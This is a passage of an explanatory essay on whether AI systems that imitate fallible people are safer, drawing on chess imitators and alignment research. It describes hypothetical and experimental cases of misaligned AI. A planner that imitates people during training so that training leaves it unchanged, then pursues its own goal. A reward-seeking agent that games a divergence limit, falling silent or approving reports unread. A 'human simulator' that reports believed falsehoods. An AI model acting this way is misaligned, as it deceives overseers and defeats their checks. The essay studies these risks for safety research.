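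Later training reduced the problem. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original. The early models' scores are a poor guide to current models, and in 2025 Evans and colleagues released a new multiple-choice version of the test because programs could exploit patterns in the old answer options. Still, human-like errors can do harm that is easy to miss in chess. Developers worked to remove these mistakes because users were asking for facts, and a model that repeats a common misconception misinforms them.

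Whether an imitated mistake is harmful depends on what the user wants from the system. A trainee teacher needs a simulated pupil who gets subtraction wrong, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together needs a correct answer rather than a common misconception.

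## Is an imitator of fallible people safer than a system trained for results?

A system trained for results may get them by methods its developers never wanted. Imitation removes the incentive to find such methods, because training rewards the system for doing what a person would do, regardless of the result. Some researchers therefore defend imitation as a safety measure, whether or not it helps supervisors predict mistakes.

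Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would very likely not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it is unlikely to take control and then let everyone die, which would make it easy to tell apart from a human.

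This assumes that the system still imitates well in situations unlike any in its training records. The records also can't show what a person would do with total power, because nobody has had it. Cohen and Hutter need to claim only that few people would choose extinction. Their conclusion is also modest, since an imitator of a careless pharmacist could hand out the wrong medicine every week and still be safe in their sense.

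Most of their paper answers six arguments that an imitator could be dangerous. One is that a network might contain a planner with its own goal, which imitates people during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time. That job doesn't require planning, so they argue that training should gradually replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, and that it is harder to make if the two parts share weights.

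Another of the six arguments is that a good imitator must be able to plan because people do, and a good enough planner might decide to take over. Cohen and Hutter answer that people plan rather lazily and that an accurate imitation would do the same. Working out a plan to predict someone also doesn't mean carrying it out.

They see far more danger in systems that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. Post-training puts today's language models somewhere between those systems and pure imitators, so the argument for pure imitators doesn't apply to them.

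### Human reasoning as a limit on ability

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal by the AI company Conjecture, describes systems that would reason like humans as well as behave like them. Its ideal chess program would play well for the same reasons that strong human players do. Developers would build such systems from parts they understand and minimise what Conjecture calls "Magic", computation that works without anyone knowing how. The aim is to keep a system's abilities within the human range, which existing laws and institutions are designed for. When in doubt, a system should fall back on "human-like failure modes" instead of doing something completely unpredictable.

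The chess imitators don't meet this standard. At a low rating setting, Maia-2 often fails to respond to threats that it detects, so its mistakes don't have the same causes as a beginner's. The same model plays much better at a higher setting. Conjecture wants a limit on what the system can do, and training it to match people's moves doesn't provide one.

Conjecture withheld most technical details because it did not want to help competitors build more powerful systems. On the forum LessWrong, several readers of *Cognitive Emulation* asked how anyone would build such a system. Others doubted that a system limited to human abilities would be safe. Nobody knows the upper limits of those abilities, and software that had them could run much faster than a person and in many copies. For example, 1,000 copies of an analyst working at ten times human speed would do about 40 years of one analyst's work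 in a day. If the analyst had a bad habit, every copy would have it too, whereas members of a human team often make different mistakes.

Conjecture bases its case on how much experience society has with people. It does not claim that people are inherently safe, or that human reasoning holds up under very unusual conditions. One reader added that developers could inspect and edit a system that imitates people, rerun it on thousands of test cases and restore an earlier version, which they could not do with an employee. Conjecture later described the approach as building AI from components trained for specific, predictable tasks. That could make a system easier to check, but none of it requires the components to make human mistakes.

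### Predicting a mistake without being prone to it

An AI system that behaves like a person may also have hidden abilities that no person has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the numbers 8,633, 89 and 97, where the first is the product of the other two. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a language model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. If the primes were large enough, no person could do the factoring.

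Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. People don't need any insight to make a slip, but predicting the slip may take a lot. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to guess your errors and play them on stage. Her performance doesn't show that she is as error-prone as you.

Maia-2 fits this description, at least in the positions that Jiao and colleagues studied. But a hard training task rewards extra ability without guaranteeing that a system acquires it. Some commenters on the essay objected that a task's difficulty is little help in predicting how a particular system will solve it. Yudkowsky replied by endorsing a narrower reading of the essay, that almost any task, including chess, keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. In chess, the reward for predicting weak players better seems to level off early, since even small networks come close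 to the maximum accuracy.

Another reply, from Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, is that people are predictors too, because they predict what they will sense next. If so, knowing that a system learned by prediction doesn't tell us whether it thinks as people do.

Yudkowsky's argument undermines any claim that imitators have only human abilities, but Cohen and Hutter don't rely on that claim. They can accept that an imitator is cleverer than the people it imitates, as long as it keeps imitating them. Its extra ability becomes more worrying if someone later trains it for results or asks it to imitate a more capable character.

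### When the imitator can't do what the person did

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees the appeal of a "copycat" that does whatever its user would do. But in his essay *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, he calls the approach seriously flawed because machines often can't do exactly what people do.

In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks. It can also knock them over just as the person does.

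Suppose the robot knocks them over with probability q and otherwise stacks them slowly. The chance that it does the same thing as the person in a given trial is 0.05 × q, which is highest when q = 1. The KL divergence from the person's behaviour is also lowest when q = 1. The person never stacks slowly, so any chance of slow stacking makes the divergence infinite, while failing every time gives log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. By both measures, the robot imitates the person best by always failing, even though the developer wants it to stack slowly and successfully.

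The person's mistakes cause part of this problem, because the robot can copy nothing else the person does. If the person never failed, these measures would no longer favour failing, but they wouldn't favour slow stacking either.

A partial remedy is to record the demonstrations while the person operates the robot by remote control, so that they contain only movements the robot can make. Christiano also suggests letting people use one AI system to help produce demonstrations for another. Remote control doesn't help when the imitator lacks judgement rather than speed. Allie could make any move a strong player could, but without search it often couldn't work out which one the player would choose.

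Christiano's fallback is to train the system to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible, but it brings back some of the problems that imitation is meant to avoid.

### Does staying close to people work in new situations?

Developers often combine the two approaches by training a system for results while limiting how far it may diverge from an imitator. The human-like chess searches described earlier are a similar compromise. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why such a limit may not guarantee acceptable behaviour.

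A system can stay within the limit and still do things that people never do, because the limit applies to its divergence from the imitator, not from the people the imitator learned from. Suppose people never delete a certain backup, but the imitator's predictions are uncertain and give deletion a probability of 1%. A system that copies the imitator exactly will delete the backup one time in a hundred. The limit doesn't prevent this, because the system's divergence from the imitator is zero even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

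The problem is worst in situations that have never occurred before. For example, one explanation of the imitator's records is that people always behave normally. Another is that they behave normally until it snows in July, and from then on do whatever earns the system the most reward. If it has never snowed in July, both explanations fit the records equally well. A careful learner gives more weight to the shorter one but can't rule out the other. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write down, the strange explanation still gets about a millionth (1/2²⁰) of the weight of the normal one.

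A system that seeks reward can use that small probability by waiting for snow in July and then acting as the strange explanation predicts. This adds about 14 nats (log 2²⁰) to the divergence, and only once. A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. More training data barely helps, because it rules out some simple surprises but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that no earlier car has recorded.

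They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned between 0 and 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive the reply was, and 0.5 for an empty one. Over the whole conversation, the agent could diverge from how Mixtral would write the teacher by at most 10 or 20 nats.

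With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either and the conversation filled up with half-point rewards. The agent used most of the 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, continued silence was likely under Mixtral itself, so staying silent used very few more. A budget of 10 nats produced a weaker form of the same behaviour. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the teacher played by unmodified Mixtral above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

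With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain if the imitator gives it a 1 in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep silent like this in even 1 in 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator while moving far from the people being imitated. However, the harm in this experiment was trivial, and the results come from six training runs. The theorem concerns an idealised learner that no computer could run.

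Even an imitator with exactly the right probabilities could lead to problems, because people make mistakes. Suppose that one reviewer in a hundred approves a report without reading it, and that a developer rewards the agent for speed. Approving one report unread with certainty would add 4.6 nats (log 100) to the agent's divergence from the imitator. If careless approvals tend to come in runs, the next ones would add less, as continued silence did, and the agent could end up routinely approving reports unread.

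Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. It keeps every model of the person that is still reasonably plausible, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose one model gives a 90% probability that the person approves a report and 10% that they reject it, and another gives 70% and 30%. The imitator approves with probability 70%, rejects with probability 10%, and asks the person the remaining 20% of the time. It never takes an action that any plausible model gives zero probability.

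As long as the list includes an accurate model of the person, any system within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) that such an imitator limits the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the person in charge, and that its requests for help soon become rare. But when Cohen and colleagues proposed this use, nobody knew how to build a practical version. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes that people make often.

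### Repeating a mistaken belief

Copying a person's errors is more dangerous when the system reports what it knows than when it acts. Suppose a developer found a way to ask Maia-2, set to a rating of 1100, whether its knight is in danger. The network detects the threat, but an 1100-rated player would often say no, so a faithful imitation would say no too. When Maia-2 plays a bad move, the supervisor can see it on the board and check it with an engine. A false answer deprives the supervisor of one way to check the system. It also matches what a supervisor of similar skill already believes, so that supervisor could easily miss the error.

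In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it knows. They wanted to avoid producing a "human simulator", a system that instead reports what a person would believe.

Human grading can favour a system that predicts what the graders believe over one that tells the truth. Suppose that people grade 1,000 statements as true or false and get 50 of them wrong. A system that always tells the truth agrees with the graders 950 times, while one that predicts their beliefs perfectly agrees 1,000 times. Better graders would shrink this gap, but with perfect grades the two systems would score the same. Their answers would differ only later, on questions that the graders can't answer.

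It is fine for an AI system to report human beliefs when someone asks for them. A chess coach, for example, may well want to know what an 1100-rated player would think of a position. But the system fails if it gives that answer to someone who asked whether the knight is safe.

### Learning from a supervisor without its errors

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation also treats copied errors as a defect. In this work, a strong model learns from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on answers from smaller models. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

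(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct training answers − supervisor's score)

If a supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on the supervisor's answers scores 70%, and the same student would score 80% after training on correct answers, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

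Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor. This agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student was copying some errors. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and the student agrees with it on 80%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so they must both be wrong on at least 10%, which is a third of the supervisor's errors.

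Adding a training term that reinforces the student's own predictions reduced this copying. On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

This finding is only partly reassuring. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had not previously learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will have learned from vast amounts of human text and may find human errors easy to copy. The chess imitators learned to reproduce many human blunders from game records, which supports that concern.

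Later theory explains why some errors are passed on and others aren't. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on a bound from earlier work:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how far the student departs from the supervisor's answers, and ε is a correction term. A student that copies every answer has no misfit, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that supervisors' accuracy alone doesn't determine what a student learns from them. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 6 when it can represent their largest errors and 3 when it can't. These results cover only simple linear learners. If something similar is true of language models, a model that has learned to represent human mistakes would filter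 out few of them.

Other researchers try to stop bad answers from reaching the student. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network predicts which of the supervisor's answers are reliable, and the student learns only from those. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors with systematic biases and retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside supervision and trains a model on its own answers, chosen to be consistent with one another. This worked better than training on answers from crowdsourced workers.

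In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% after five more days. But the gain did not carry over to production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, so the problem of copied errors remains open.

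### Which arguments depend on the mistakes?

If the mistakes were removed from an imitator's training records and nothing else changed, Cohen and Hutter's argument would be just as strong. The argument depends on people's goals and how hard they pursue them, and people who avoid mistakes don't take over the world either. Conjecture's proposal would keep its main feature, human-like reasoning that developers understand. It would lose only the familiarity of its failures, which is worth having if supervisors handle familiar failures better.

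Yudkowsky's objection would also still apply, since predicting careful work can take more ability than producing it. But several other dangers would be smaller. Christiano's robot would have no failures to copy, an agent rewarded for speed would have no careless approvals to exploit, and a human simulator would have fewer false beliefs to repeat.

The mistakes therefore add to the risks of imitation and contribute little to the argument that it is safe. A developer can remove mistakes by filtering the records or combining several people's choices, and still train the system to imitate people. Rewarding the system for better results would also remove many mistakes, but it would bring back the pressure to get results by any available means.

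## Can supervisors have predictability without the mistakes?

A supervisor can find out what people would do in a situation without having the working system imitate them. Several other designs, like the robots that planned clear routes, avoid copying human errors, but each helps with only part of a supervisor's work.

### A human model beside a strong system

The Maia project's website already pairs a human model with a strong engine. Maia Chess's *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) describes an analysis page that shows Stockfish's evaluation of each move next to Maia-2's predictions of human play. One graph shows how likely players of each rating are to choose a given move. A "blunder meter" shows how often a player of a chosen rating would make a good, acceptable or bad move.

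Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) gives a position where this would help. White has a big advantage and can advance a pawn to b6, attacking Black's queen. This tempting move loses most of the advantage because the queen can then capture on c5. Capturing on a6 instead is decisive. The original Maia networks for players rated 1100 to 1400 predict b6, and those for 1500 to 1900 predict the capture on a6. A supervisor rated 1300 could see that the move they were about to approve is a typical mistake at their level, whereas an AI imitating 1300-rated players would probably play it.

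KL-regularised search chooses moves partly by how likely a human would be to play them, but here the human model doesn't affect what the engine plays, so an auditor can still see the engine's full strength.

Anyone can build such a pair. *Maia-3*, code published by CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, lists the most likely human moves at a chosen rating. It also scores them, but the scores are forecasts of how a game between people would end, so the supervisor still needs an engine to judge the moves.

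### Choosing which actions to review

Few supervisors have time to compare every action the strong system proposes with the human model's prediction, but software could do it for them. The human model estimates the probability that a competent person would choose the proposed action in the same situation. If that probability is below a threshold and a mistake would do serious harm, the software holds the action for the supervisor to review, along with an explanation, and it lets all other actions proceed.

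Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. An invoice for €40,000 is due in four weeks, and the agent proposes to pay it today. According to the human model, only 2% of competent clerks would do so. That is below the 5% threshold and the sum is large, so the proposal goes to the supervisor. In its explanation, the agent cites a contract clause that offers a 3% discount for payment within five days. The supervisor reads the clause and approves the payment, which saves €1,200. The rule flagged a good action because it was unusual, and it would often do the same with a system that outperforms people.

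The threshold determines how much work the rule creates. In the next example, also invented, an agent proposes 1,000 high-stakes actions, 20 of them harmful.

| Human model's probability | Harmful actions | Sound actions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 8 | 20 |
| 1% to 5% | 5 | 60 |
| 5% to 20% | 3 | 150 |
| 20% or more | 4 | 750 |

Each threshold sends a different share of these actions to the supervisor.

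| Threshold | Actions to review | Harmful actions that skip review | Extra reviews per extra harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 93 | 7 | 13 |
| 20% | 246 | 4 | 51 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 189 |

Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% adds 65 reviews and brings five more harmful actions to the supervisor's attention. Going from 20% to reviewing everything adds 754 reviews to reach the last four. The supervisor may also fail to recognise a harmful action on review, especially after dozens of false alarms.

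The last four are mistakes that competent people often make too. For example, a fraudulent email may announce that a supplier has changed banks. If many clerks would update the account number, the human model gives that action a high probability and the payment goes out. The rule is good at catching errors that people rarely make, but it misses the ones that people and the AI share. Those need a different check, such as a phone call to the supplier whenever bank details change.

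Modelling a more skilled person can narrow this gap. In the chess position above, a model of 1300-rated players would let b6 through, while a model of 1600-rated players would be more likely to flag it.

A low probability can also mean that there are many good options. If 50 wordings of an email are equally good, each has a probability of 2%, and a 5% threshold would flag them all. A developer could avoid this by grouping similar actions, or by comparing the proposed action with the most likely one.

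The human model will sometimes be wrong. Even in chess, the top prediction of the human model in *Chessformer* differs from the move the person played in 43% of positions. The review rule depends more on whether the model's small probabilities are accurate. Distinguishing a true rate of 1% from 2% takes roughly 1,000 recorded decisions, and most kinds of work lack such records. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people take over from AI agents that work on websites, when they do so and whether they hand control back. Records like these could help predict when a supervisor would want to step in, but not what a competent person would do instead.

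Hospitals already apply a similar rule to people's decisions. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes software that learns from past records which drugs are usually ordered in which circumstances, then flags orders that are very unlikely for a particular patient. When Gordon Schiff and colleagues checked one system's alerts against patients' charts, about three-quarters of the alerts were valid, and three-quarters of the valid ones were useful.

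That study looked only at alerts, so it could not show what the software had missed. A review, *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, describes a different system that found only 26% of atypical orders. It wrongly flagged just 3% of ordinary orders, but ordinary orders are so much more common that only 35% of its flags were right. When the same researchers looked for atypical combinations of a patient's drugs instead of single orders, their system found 75% of them but also flagged 18% of ordinary combinations.

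Even a correct alert may not require action. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports tests of software that flagged 19% to 32% of prescriptions, depending on the hospital and period. Nearly all the alerts were technically correct, but pharmacists intervened after only 12 of 88 at one hospital and 82 of 310 at another.

The explanation sent with a flagged action can help or mislead. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers faster when they saw relevant passages or a language model's explanation, and they were no less accurate overall. But for lists and summaries, they were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the full document, and the explanations made them rely more on the AI. An explanation that names a contract clause is safer because the supervisor can read the clause.

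A developer who adopts this rule should avoid rewarding the acting system for getting past it, because that reward could teach the system to make harmful actions look ordinary.

### A strong system that suits a weaker partner

Another option is to train or design the strong system so that a less skilled partner can take over from it. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two forms of team chess, where each side has a strong and a weak player. In tag-team games, a coin flip before every move decides which of them plays it. In hand-and-brain games, the strong player (the "brain") names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks weaker moves that suit his partner better.

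In the main tests, the weak player was the Maia network for 1100-rated players, and the opposing team's strong player was Leela. Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner. The first adds search to Maia to explore the moves its partner would probably make. The second, the look-ahead agent, averages over what its partner might do. In tag-team games, it considers every combination of who might play the next two half-moves and chooses the move with the best average chance of winning. The third is Leela with extra training on team games.

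The table shows their scores, with draws counted as half a win. Leela's own team would score 50% against an identical team. The last column shows the scores of the tag-team versions playing alone.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
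| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela's team in both formats, although Leela is far stronger in ordinary chess. The look-ahead agent's score of 14% puts it about 315 points below Leela by the Elo formula. In tag-team games, the look-ahead agent's own moves lowered its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lowered that chance by an average of only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

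The bottom row is closest to the proposal because its senior partner makes the same kinds of mistakes as the junior one. That senior partner did much worse than Leela, which does not adjust its play for its partner. In these games, a good partner had to know the other player's weaknesses without having them itself.

Some of the gain came from setting traps for the other team's weak player. A version of the look-ahead agent that only tried to help its partner scored 57.0%, and one that only set traps scored 62.5%. Supervision involves no opposing team, so only helping the partner would be useful there.

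The agents also had to know their partner's style. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, the look-ahead agent and retrained Leela each scored only 44%. The results were better with models of 23 individual Lichess players. The look-ahead agent planned for the general Maia network nearest to each player's rating, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23 models. Its median score was 53.3%.

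Hamade and colleagues compare the tag-team format to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand over to its driver at any moment. Such an agent should help most with correcting, since the supervisor takes over in a situation they can handle. But no people played in the experiments, and nobody had to notice a problem before taking over. An auditor watching these agents would also underestimate what the underlying engine can do, though by less than if they were watching an imitator of 1100-rated players.

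### Teaching people how the system thinks

A developer can teach a system's supervisors instead of changing the system. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its internal numbers for patterns that accompany particular plans. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

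Four grandmasters, rated between 2600 and 2800, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then attempted new ones on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakened the black king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

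The grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster had only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so these gains amount to five, three, two and one more puzzles solved. In total, they solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then missed it in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

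Teaching could help a supervisor anticipate a system's moves and understand the reasons for them, which makes it more useful for auditing than the other options. But even after the lesson, some of the world's best players missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. An ordinary supervisor might learn much less, and would have to learn again when the developer replaced the system. Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's strengths, but a supervisor would also need to know its weaknesses.

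### Stating confidence or declining a task

A system can also warn its supervisor when it is likely to be wrong, or decline the task. Suppose it would make 100 errors if it did all 1,000 tasks, but it declines the 200 it is least sure of. If 60 of the errors would have been in those 200, its error rate on the tasks it does falls from 10% to 5%, and the supervisor has 200 tasks to do. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, declining 200 tasks avoids only about 20 errors, and its error rate on the rest stays at about 10%.

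*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether such warnings help people check. In the study, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from a language model that got half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw none of these.

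The single score seemed to guide people's checking. Those who saw it reported searching the web for about 40% of the model's correct answers and slightly more than half of its wrong ones. The group without scores showed no reliable difference between the two. But neither the single score nor the other displays made people's final answers more accurate. People were right 62% of the time with the single score and 66% of the time without any score, a gap that chance could explain.

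The more detailed displays had some unwanted effects. People who saw a score for each step clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. Those who saw highlighted words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the group without scores. The model was GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, so more accurate warnings might work better.

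In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and adding an explanation did not change their confidence. An overconfident system could therefore make its supervisor overconfident too.

Declining a task also affects how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser withheld advice from some participants on two of the first six decisions, then gave everyone advice on the last two.

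Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, 53% switched to the AI's recommendation if it had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the others, the shares were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be chance. People who consider themselves experts may therefore pay more attention to an AI that sometimes stays silent, perhaps because they tire of weighing its advice every time. However, all the AI's advice in the experiment was sound, and these people might also have accepted more bad advice if it had given any. The AI also withheld advice at random, so people couldn't use its silence to decide when to check.

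An auditor can't rely much on a model's stated confidence, because it is another output that may be wrong. It can also fail on the tasks where a supervisor most needs it, as GPT-5-mini's did on questions about deception.

### Where imitated mistakes are useful

Some people want a system that makes human mistakes, such as a chess player who needs practice against the errors club opponents make. Maia's website lets players choose an opening and play on from there against a Maia model of the strength they choose, with feedback on the critical decisions at the end. A bad move by the program does no damage because the game is only practice.

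A tutor needs a model that can predict mistakes, but the model doesn't always have to make them. When players made terrible blunders, such as leaving a queen to be taken, the original Maia networks predicted the exact move about a quarter of the time. Maia Chess suggests using these predictions to separate predictable blunders from random ones. Students can then work on the mistakes that are predictable for their rating. Further training on one player's games raised the accuracy of the move predictions to as much as 65%, so a tutor could also look for that player's own habits.

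Realistic mistakes also matter when developers test AI agents on simulated users. Real customers give the wrong order number, forget to mention things and lose patience. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that language models playing users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. This created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than with real people.

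*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the shopper. The simulations overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer who relied on them could miss problems that mainly affect those customers.

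Developers can't yet rely on standard tests to reveal a poor simulation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examined four sets of tests for simulated users. When the simulated users gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, the agents' scores and rankings changed, but none of the four sets of tests detected the bias.

Imitated mistakes could help train supervisors. A company that runs reliance drills, the exercises with planted errors described earlier, could use an imitator to produce the human-like errors. Its reviewers would get realistic practice, and the system doing the real work would not have to make those mistakes.
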